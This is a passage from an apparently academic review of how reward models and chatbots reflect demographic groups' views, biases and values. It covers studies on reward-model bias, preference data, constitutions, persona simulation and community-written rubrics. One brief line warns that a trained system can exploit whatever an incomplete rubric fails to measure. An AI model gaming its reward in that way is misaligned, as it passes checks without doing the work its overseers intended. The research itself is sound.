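Here $\omega$ is one answer, and the sum runs over all the answers to that question. The alignment between the model's distribution $D_1$ and a group's distribution $D_2$, over a set of questions $Q$, is

$$A(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathcal{D}(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{\mathcal{D}^*}\right)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a distance between the two distributions and $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the largest value it can take, so an alignment of 1 is a perfect match. For answers with a natural order, Yang used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and by how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. If 80% of a group agrees with a statement and a reward model gives "agree" a probability of 60%, the distance is 0.2 and the alignment is 0.8.

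The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the reward model, ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on the PRISM conversation dataset. But the reward models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. Yang reports that the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

The correlations for individual traits suggest some caution about that last finding:

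| Trait | Rank correlation between reward models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

The models consistently ranked people earning under $30,000 well but agreed much less about region and education, so the income result is better supported. Correlations are also crude when a trait has few groups. For example, if five models order citizens and non-citizens one way and two order them the other way, the correlation is 0.05.

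Yang argues that the order of the groups matters more than the level of alignment, because training with a reward model depends on relative rewards. But the relative rewards that matter are those between competing answers to the same question. Two reward models could rank the groups in the same order and still prefer different answers, so they could train a chatbot to respond differently.

This study measures shared opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about feature weights. Its main comparison also doesn't show how a reward model treats a low-income user.

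### Why an earlier study found the opposite

In 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* introduced OpinionQA and the original version of the alignment formula. It tested nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. The base models gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The table compares one of OpenAI's base models with the latest feedback-trained model in the study.

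| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model was less aligned with all four groups than the base model was, but the drop was smaller for liberals and high earners, so it ended up closest to them. Its answers also varied far less than people's. It typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, and its approval of Joe Biden was nearly unanimous, which isn't true even of Democrats. It was closer to conservatives on religion, so it was liberal on average but not on every question.

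The researchers note that the groups the model matched resemble the workers who rated answers for OpenAI. According to the company's published description, those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The researchers couldn't confirm the connection because OpenAI hadn't published the data behind the models they tested.

Yang's reward models look more like the 2023 base models than the feedback-trained ones, at least on income, even though developers use reward models in feedback training. The two studies tested unrelated systems. Yang's seven reward models are all open, and none trained text-davinci-003. Different raters could have given them different preferences, and a reward model may also keep some of its base model's views.

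The alignment formula could produce part of the contrast even if the preferences were the same. Suppose 55% of group X and 80% of group Y agree with a statement. A reward model slightly prefers "agree", so the formula gives that answer a probability of 52%. A chatbot trained with this reward model then learns to choose "agree" 99% of the time.

| | Alignment with X | Alignment with Y |
|---|---|---|
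| Reward model (52% agree) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot (99% agree) | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The reward model seems to represent X and the chatbot Y, but both favour the same answer. Neither study tested this explanation, though text-davinci-003's near-certain answers make it plausible.

The first row also shows how a model with hardly any preference can seem to represent a group whose members are evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found that this happens in practice in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 language models 25 questions from a US census survey. Many of the models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". After the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models gave every answer nearly the same probability. On this survey and others, models seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were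 closest to an even split.

That finding concerns language models, so it may not carry over to Yang's reward models. A simple check would be to replace the reward model with one that gives every answer the same reward. If low-income Southerners still ranked near the top, their rank would be weak evidence of reward models' preferences.

### Telling a model whom to represent

Both studies also tried to bring the models' answers closer to a group's by changing the prompt. They used three methods: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the group's defining trait with the answer filled in.

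In the 2023 study, the prompts moved most language models somewhat closer to the group, but by about the same amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. Yang found that most reward models matched a group slightly better without the prompt than with it. This may be because developers train chatbots to follow instructions about a role, but train reward models to judge whether an answer is good. A prompt such as "answer as if you were over 65" may therefore not change how a reward model scores answers.

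If the same is true of newer reward models, a hospital couldn't correct a reward that ignores the family by adding "the reader belongs to group 2" to the prompt. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, and some of the models were small even then, so the finding needs to be tested again on newer ones.

### The same response with a different prompt

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested how a model treats demographic groups rather than whose views it shares. The researchers wrote 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. The person's race or gender was not supposed to affect the right answer in any pair. The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt and kept those with no racial or gendered words that would need swapping. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B,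 an open reward model, then scored each remaining response twice, once with each version of the prompt.

| | White instead of Black | Male instead of female |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in reward | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Share of comparisons with a higher reward | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Gain for responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Gain for responses written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

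Since the response was identical, only the prompt can explain the difference. This is direct evidence that the reward model treats prompts about different groups differently. It doesn't show that the model's preferences match those of white people or men, because nobody compared them.

The average gain is less harmful in training than it looks, because the training method in this study compares each response only with others to the same prompt. If every response to a prompt about a man gets an extra 0.24, the extra cancels out. The gain could still mislead someone who used the raw scores to check whether a chatbot serves men and women equally well. Reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so their training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

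The last two rows of the table matter more for training. Responses written for the white or male prompt gained more from the swap than responses written for the other prompt. Half the gap between those rows is the bonus a response gets under the prompt it was written for, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus doesn't cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared, so it changes which one scores highest. A chatbot can therefore earn more reward by adapting its answers to the person's race or gender, even when neither is relevant.

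Demir and colleagues found that this happened when they trained a small language model on these rewards. Its responses became more helpful overall, but they also differed more between groups in substance, in tone and in how capable they assumed the person was. The starting model had little bias of this kind because its previous round of training included no conversations about people. The best remedy they tried scored the responses for both groups under the same prompt and penalised any gap, but it only slowed the growth of the differences.

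It isn't clear why the reward model gives higher scores to white and male prompts. It may give lower scores to responses that don't acknowledge a prompt's mention of a Black person or a woman. The higher scores for responses paired with the prompt they were written for are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it.

Other reward models may well behave differently. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the pronoun was male or female. An earlier Skywork model scored the male version higher in about 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in about 65%. Of 16 dedicated reward models, six tended to score the male version higher, four tended to score the female version higher, and six showed no clear tendency. The results also depended on the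 prompt, and Skywork's figure fell to about 61% when an instruction asked to complete the sentence.

The models agreed more about stereotypes. Twelve of the 16 significantly preferred sentences with gender stereotypes to sentences that contradicted them, and none had the opposite preference. ArmoRM-8B had almost no preference between pronouns but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely. An overall bias score can also hide biases that offset each other. The earlier Skywork model scored close to zero because it favoured stereotypes about gender and occupation but avoided those about race and religion.

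### When a person's group is relevant

Treating groups differently is sometimes right. A question about health risks, for example, may have different correct answers for men and women. Demir and colleagues therefore sorted their prompt pairs into three kinds. The answer should stay the same in 1,737 pairs, such as those asking for cooking instructions. It should change in 379, such as those asking for notable female or male filmmakers. Either approach is acceptable in the other 466, such as those asking for advice before a blind date.

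GPT-5.6 Sol labeled whether someone's race or gender matters for an answer, following a policy that the researchers had developed with experts. The labels are therefore a language model's own relevance judgments, and the researchers acknowledge that people could reasonably dispute them. For example, someone who thinks of cooking as part of a family's heritage might want different instructions for different readers, but a chatbot that gave them would be biased according to these labels.

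The same difficulty arises with the patient letter. A hospital could add f2 only for patients from communities where most people belong to group 2. Its letters would match each community's usual view of what matters, but the hospital would be treating patients differently because of where they come from. If a patient from one of these communities wanted to tell nobody about an illness, they would still get a letter that involves the family.

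## Where the assumptions enter during training

Suppose a language model leaves "involves the family" off its list for the patient letter. Several stages of training could have produced that omission. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate example answers. People or other AI systems then compare pairs of answers, and developers use these preference labels to train the model further, often through a reward model. Some developers also write guidelines for the model's behaviour and use them to produce or grade training answers. The omission could come from hospital letters on the web, from raters who liked short letters, or from a guideline about respecting the patient's own choices.

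### How to tell the sources apart

The simplest approach is to check whether a model and its training data have the same slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the positions in samples of training documents with those in the models' answers on eight political issues, such as migration and welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88 and was already strong in most models before any fine-tuning.

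The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the documents caused the answers. The pretraining datasets also correlated with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on about as well as its own.

A better test changes one source and keeps the others fixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both models' instruction data. They repeated the training with three random seeds because chance can change the result. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

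Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, but neither grouping separated the models well. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

A full version of this test for the patient letter would combine two base models, two sets of preference labels and two guidelines, giving eight models to train several times each. Researchers would ask each model to list the features of a good letter and then to choose between pairs of letters, to see whether each source affects which features the model proposes or how it weights them. Each study below changes only one or two of these sources, and most measure something other than features.

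### Reward models that prefer freedom or love

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of the original model remains after this training. They studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

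Each reward model scored a set of possible one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions were about the worst thing instead. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled. Its agency words concern individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and its communion words concern relationships ("love", "family").

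For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups) was 0.40 to 0.43, which psychologists would call small to medium.

The Llama-based models preferred agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. When Christian and colleagues searched the models' whole shared vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Llama-based model included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

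To find where the difference came from, the researchers compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns. They found the same split both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model. In theory, training a model $\pi_1$ with a suitable reward can turn it into any other model $\pi_2$, and the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ would be

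$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here $c(x)$ is the same for every answer and $\beta$ sets the scale. The ratio can be very large for junk words that both models almost never produce, so the researchers multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. If Gemma answers "freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 60%, the score is 0.35 × log 6, or about 0.63. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger ratio but a score of almost zero.

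By one calculation, a reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B would have to favour "Freedom" most out of about 85,000 entries and "Love" second least, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How long the difference lasts

The ten reward models had different developers, sizes and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference labels with the same settings. Any difference between the resulting reward models would have to come from the starting models.

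When the researchers trained on about 77,000 labelled pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. They also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference. More data narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 pairs were needed to largely remove it.

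Even that much data didn't close the gap for every base model. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from the Llama-based models after 106,000 pairs. Another team's two reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also preserve its preferences, so the figure doesn't show how much data ordinary training would need.

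The new experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters on the same labels might remove more of the gap.

This is strong evidence that the choice of base model affects how reward models rank words. It is weaker evidence about the effect of pretraining text, because Llama and Gemma differ in more than their text and nobody changed the text alone. It also doesn't show that the base model affects which features a reward model treats as relevant. A reward model can rank "family" highly as the greatest thing in the world and still score a hospital letter no higher for mentioning relatives.

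### Weights on honesty and kindness

The nearest evidence on weights comes from a study of tact, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The prompt described someone who had baked a cake and asked what a friend thought of it, and gave the friend's true opinion as one to five stars. The language model then chose what the friend would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to providing accurate information, making the baker feel good, and coming across as honest or kind.

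Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained with two sets of preference labels and two training methods, making eight combinations. With either set of labels, Qwen put more weight than Llama on information and less on how the speaker came across. Training on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI, raised the weight on information more than training on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments from Anthropic. HH-RLHF led to more weight on the baker's feelings.

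Both sources therefore affected the weights. But the developers had already instruction-trained the starting models, so the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama may not come from pretraining. The researchers also supplied all three goals, so the study can't show whether training changes which considerations a model would think of.

### Example answers can set a model's positions

Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction data had relatively little effect on cognitive biases, but fine-tuning can have a large effect on a model's political positions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout training, and found that supervised fine-tuning changed them quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of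 a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

Training on standard preference labels then changed the models' positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style, seldom in position. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote new pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO, a common training method, changed the models' positions substantially. PPO, another common method, hardly changed them, probably because it penalises departures from the starting model.

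This is compatible with the results on base models because the studies address different questions. Suppose two base models start with weights of 0.1 and 0.5 on involving the family, and training on the same labels raises both by 0.3. The labels cause the increase, but the weights still differ by 0.4 because the base models started that far apart.

### What preference datasets reward

Preference labels record which answer won but usually not why. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to recover the reasons without deciding in advance what to look for:

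1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, describes these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
3. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis".
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

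The features captured about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, so they explain much, but not all, of the labelling. The table gives some of the results for five datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
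| PRISM | Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Some datasets reward features that others penalise. Jokes help an answer on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A developer who combines these datasets is training a model on contradictory judgments of what makes an answer good.

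The differences between the datasets may reflect more than a contrast between irreverent Reddit users and cautious paid annotators, because the datasets also differ in their questions, their answers and the instructions people received. Somebody who upvotes a joke on a forum might not want one from a chatbot. To separate the effect of the people from that of the setting, the same people would have to label pairs from several datasets.

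The sustainability result shows that such a reading can be badly wrong. About 75% of the people who labelled Community Alignment describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues found from the conversations that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. For example, one user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing answer began with a lecture on renting or buying second-hand.

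The labellers judged that sustainability wasn't very relevant to this question. But the label doesn't record that reason, so a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, even when a user asks for it.

A model also can't learn a preference from labels about a feature that never varies across the answers being compared. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers differed more in content, and came from one model told to write four answers with "diverse values". If every letter in a dataset addressed only the patient, labellers couldn't express a preference for involving the family, even if they all had one.

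There is some evidence that labellers' backgrounds affect the weights. In Community Alignment, the weight on "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices" varied with the labeller's country, and the weight on community and social relationships varied with their politics. Movva and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant, but not which countries or parties favour what. They also left out conversations that weren't in English. Individuals differed most on a stylistic feature, whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points.

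One of their experiments does show that changing labels changes a feature's weight. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, reversed the labels, and retrained a reward model from the same base. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities didn't suffer. A fairly small number of labels can therefore reverse how a reward model treats a feature if they all concern that feature.

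### Written guidelines

Guidelines are the easiest source to read. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces changes to the constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The 2023 version drew on most of the first 27 articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But we can't infer what a model learned from a guideline just by knowing where the guideline came from.

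In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the guideline. They wrote four constitutions, three based on major ethical theories and one that told the AI to serve human goals. A large language model revised answers to the same prompts under each constitution, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of one small model on each set of revised answers. Each copy took on the outlook of its constitution. For example, the copy trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with statements that judge actions by their results than with statements about following rules. This happened even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

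That is good evidence that guidelines can cause differences in stated values, at least when the guidelines differ as sharply as these do. But the larger model had to interpret each constitution, so its own assumptions about what the text required also entered the training answers.

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, is closer to the patient letter, although it put the guidelines in the prompt and didn't train on them. It tested ten open models on ethical dilemmas from clinical practice, and other language models scored the answers on twelve criteria covering patient autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Guidance from the World Health Organization raised the autonomy score for every model except Llama-3-8B, whose scores fell on all four principles. A short "first, do no harm" prompt lowered the autonomy score for eight of the ten models, in some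 cases only slightly.

A guideline can therefore change which considerations appear in medical advice, but the effect differs between models. None of the twelve criteria mentions the patient's family, so the benchmark couldn't measure whether any guideline makes a model more likely to involve the family.

### From a training source to a culture

The evidence that these sources affect weighting is uneven. In controlled experiments, both base models and preference labels affected how much a model valued particular features, though the features tested were tact and refusals. The controlled evidence on guidelines used in training concerns stated values. None of these experiments tested whether any source affects proposal, the step at which the letter-writing model left out the family, because none asked the retrained models to list what matters.

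Even if the base model were proven to have an effect, that wouldn't show which culture the assumptions came from. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies but differ on agency and communion, so an explanation based on "Western training text" would also have to account for Gemma's weaker preference for the individual. Qwen's results don't clearly point to a Chinese influence either. It prefers communion words, but in the study of tact it generally put slightly less weight than Llama on the other person's feelings.

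The same habit can have more than one origin, even within the pretraining text. A model might address letters only to patients because American authors value independence or because privacy rules shape hospital letters in many countries. Fine-tuning examples are another possible origin, and they often come from an older model. The answers in WildChat are from GPT-3.5, so their neutrality on immigration reflects OpenAI's training choices at least as much as the users' views.

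To show that a culture's text was the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text by authors from different cultures, matched for topic and type of document. The closest attempt described earlier, which trained a model further on Arabic, was inconclusive. Changing the language of the prompt can't answer the question either, because it doesn't change the training.

Testing the effect of labels would take far fewer resources. A hospital could have readers from groups 1 and 2 label the same pairs of letters, including some that involve the family and some that don't, and then train a reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same base model. If only the model trained on group 2's labels gave more weight to involving the family, those readers' judgments would be the cause. The hospital still couldn't attribute the difference to their nationality or religion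 without checking whether other people who share it label the letters the same way.

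## Ways to bring in other people's features and weights

A hospital whose letters leave out the family can add features to its list or change how much the listed ones count. Developers have added features by telling a model to imagine other people, pooling the lists of several models, and asking the people concerned. They have changed the weights by refitting them to a group's choices or training a separate reward model for each group.

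### Telling a model to answer as someone else

The easiest approach is to describe a person in the prompt and ask what that person would want. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested how much of such a description affects the answer. Silicon sampling means replacing survey respondents with a language model that answers in character. Wang described 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey to a model, then compared its answers with theirs on 42 questions about topics such as trust, immigration and wellbeing.

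When Qwen 2.5-7B received only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03, essentially zero. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Richer profiles, with up to 20 variables including education, income and political orientation, brought no consistent further gain. In every version, the model's answers barely predicted what individual respondents had said. Wang concludes that a country's name brings up a single assumption about the country, which details about the person don't change.

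The country averages weren't very accurate either. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries, without any language model, gave better estimates of a country's answers. Both models in the study are small and date from 2024, so stronger ones may make better use of a profile. Survey answers are only indirect evidence about features. But if the same thing happens with the patient letter, adding "the patient is from India" to the prompt would give every Indian patient the same list.

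Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) proposed an alternative to country labels in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They took real people's answers to the World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and turned each person's answers into a short description of their values. A model answered other survey questions once for each description, and the researchers averaged the results to predict the country's answers.

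The tests covered ten countries and models from five families, including GPT 5.4 and Gemma 4. For most combinations of model and country, the value descriptions gave smaller errors than a country label or a demographic profile. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana that models usually predict badly. Adding nationality to a value description made only a modest difference.

The simulated answers still varied too little. A common remedy is to flatten the model's probabilities, but this also pulls the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction. If $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ and $r_k$ is its position on the scale, the new probability is

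$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

A larger $T$ flattens the distribution, and $\beta$ is chosen to restore the original average. Suppose a model gives three ordered answers probabilities of 2%, 30% and 68%, for an average of 2.66. Flattening with $T = 2$ changes these to about 9%, 36% and 54% and lowers the average to 2.45. Correcting with $\beta$ gives about 4%, 26% and 70%, which restores the average to 2.66 but leaves the answers slightly more spread out than they were originally.

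This method needs survey data from the people it simulates, so a hospital would have to survey group 2 before simulating it. Abels and colleagues claim accuracy only for whole populations, not for individuals, and they tested the method only on existing survey questions.

Personas might be more useful for suggesting features than for estimating opinions, because a feature needs to come up only once to get onto a list. *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (2026) uses personas to find different ways of reading a chart and makes no claim about how many real viewers would read it each way. A hospital could similarly collect suggestions from a hundred patient personas and let real patients decide which matter.

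Personas would probably still give a narrower range of suggestions than real people. In *Persona Generators* (2026), the best set of generated personas covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, compared with 91.1% for a fresh sample of humans. In DOCKETBench, telling a model to write as a union changed its position more than the points it raised. A persona for group 2 might therefore argue warmly for the letter's existing features and still not mention the family.

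### Pooling several lists

Different models might leave out different features. If each of five models has a 10% chance of naming "involves the family" and their omissions are independent, at least one will name it 41% of the time. The chance stays close to 10% if they all omit it for the same reason.

The evidence suggests that models' lists differ but share some gaps. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics describes a study, GER-Eval, in which each model wrote consistent rubrics but different models' rubrics diverged. The survey also reports that models tend to neglect requirements that a request implies but doesn't state. This fits *RubricBench*, where Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between model-written and human-written rubrics for all seven models they tested. One of their examples of an implied requirement is that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks. A letter's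 duty to the family is the same kind of requirement for readers in group 2.

Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem. *GenRubric* (2026) used rubrics from Qwen3.5-397B, a large general-purpose model, to rank responses to 700 questions in healthcare, finance, law and research. These rankings had a correlation of only about 0.29 with rankings from expert rubrics.

Pooling also makes the list much longer. When *Rubricon* combined five drafts of each rubric, the average correlation with human rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.402, but the number of criteria rose from 20.6 to 103.2. Its own method, which adds and removes criteria selectively, reached a correlation of 0.428 with 32.3 criteria. Extra criteria can do harm. In ALGAE's tests, GPT-4o listed all the features at once, and a few demonstrations couldn't reveal which ones to ignore. But short lists can be risky too, since *A Survey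 on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can exploit whatever an incomplete rubric doesn't measure.

Someone therefore has to choose from the pool. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) uses five different processes to generate criteria and ranks the results without seeing the experts' rubric. It identifies the ranking, not the generation, as the limit on the final rubric. For the letter, "involves the family" might well be in the pool and still not reach the final list. If a hospital kept only the criteria that most models had named, it would discard f2 because only one model had named it.

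A rule for merging lists can have the same effect. Fu and colleagues had a language model write up to ten criteria in each of several roles, such as a linguist and an AI researcher. Their merging prompt keeps at most 20 criteria and excludes contradictory ones as "perspective-specific artifacts, not universal quality criteria". If one role asked for a letter that brings in the family and another asked for a letter addressed to the patient alone, the merged rubric would probably include neither criterion. The rule makes sense for a single shared standard, but it removes the disagreements this hospital needs to know about.

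### Criteria written with the people concerned

The most direct way to learn what group 2 would put on the list is to ask its members. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* reports on hour-long online workshops with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Participants looked at photographs and AI-generated images of two objects from their own culture, or listened to descriptions of them. They said which images were fit to show the public and why, then listed the most important criteria. The researchers turned these discussions into six rubrics containing 48 yes-or-no criteria.

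Next, the researchers generated 50 new images of each object with five image models and checked them against the rubrics. An image passed only if it met every criterion.

| Object | Community | Passed, checked by a person | Passed, checked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | Blind and low-vision people, UK | 40% | 44% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | Tamil Nadu | 18% | 12% |
| Kasavu saree | Kerala | 12% | 21% |
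| Mridangam (drum) | Tamil Nadu | 10% | 21% |
| Braille notetaker | Blind and low-vision people, UK | 8% | 20% |
| Chundan Vallam (snake boat) | Kerala | 0% | 17% |

This test is strict because it requires every criterion to be met, and one person checked each set of images. A good list of criteria doesn't guarantee good scoring. GPT-4o agreed with the person more than 80% of the time on 44% of the criteria, but less than half the time on 10%. For example, it could reliably judge whether a cane was white, but not whether raised dots formed valid braille.

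The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics. Its criteria for the saree largely matched the community's. For the drum, it left out the black circle on the drumhead, which is necessary for the instrument's tone. For the braille notetaker, it required a display "for visual feedback", which the device's intended users can't see. This is direct evidence that a model's proposals can be similar to one community's and very different from another's, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

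Better knowledge wouldn't settle every case. Braille notetakers can have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, so an image showing either is accurate. The blind participants preferred the braille keyboard because it draws attention to tactile culture and supports their campaigns for investment in accessible technology. A model that knew everything about the device would still not know which version they wanted to represent them.

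Participants also disagreed with each other on a third of the workshop images. When a criterion was highly contested, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, the researchers left it out. They acknowledge that this may reproduce the dominant view within a community. A workshop with members of both groups could lose f2 in the same way. The hospital would do better to keep a contested feature and estimate its weight separately for each group. That way it can still set a weight to zero later, without having ruled the feature out at the start.

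It is hard to decide whether participants should see examples before writing their criteria. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, an expert fixes the criteria and their weights before any model has answered, so the answers can't influence them, and then adds penalties for the mistakes each model makes. The workshops instead began with images, which helped people notice and describe faults they might not have thought of otherwise. For the letter, readers could write a list first, then look at some letters and add to it.

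The main drawback is how much of people's time this takes. The British participants received £75 each, and 27 people in total produced rubrics for six objects. Companies with worldwide products would need to consult thousands of communities. The researchers suggest that people could correct a model's draft instead of starting from nothing, and that a full workshop would be worthwhile where they find the draft badly wrong. This would save effort, but people correcting a plausible draft may not notice that the family is missing.

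### Inferring or asking what one person cares about

A robot that works with one person doesn't need to know what a whole community thinks. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method in which GPT-4 decides which objects a robot sees. The original method uses only the wording of the command, and "throw away the can" doesn't indicate that a laptop on the floor matters, even if the person always walks around laptops.

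The newer method looks for unexplained changes in the person's behaviour:

1. The robot compares two demonstrations of the same command. If the paths differ but the features it considers relevant are the same, the person must be responding to something else.
2. GPT-4 receives descriptions of the two scenes, suggests preferences that could explain the change, and gives each a probability.
3. If one explanation stands out, the robot adopts it. Otherwise, it asks the person.
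4. GPT-4 chooses the relevant objects again, this time taking the preference into account.

The robot decides whether to ask by calculating the entropy of the probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If GPT-4 gives one explanation a probability of 90% and two others 5% each, the entropy is about 0.4 with natural logarithms. This is below the researchers' threshold of 1, so the robot doesn't ask. It would ask if there were four equally likely explanations, because the entropy would then be about 1.4.

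In nine simulated scenarios with commonplace preferences, such as avoiding hot objects, the method tended to do better than the original, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. The researchers then recruited 12 people for tasks with more personal preferences, such as picking up a favourite food. Robots that asked about these preferences did better than those that guessed, and participants found describing a preference in words much less frustrating and effortful than correcting a list of objects. A real robot given demonstrations of avoiding a drill also learned to avoid a laptop.

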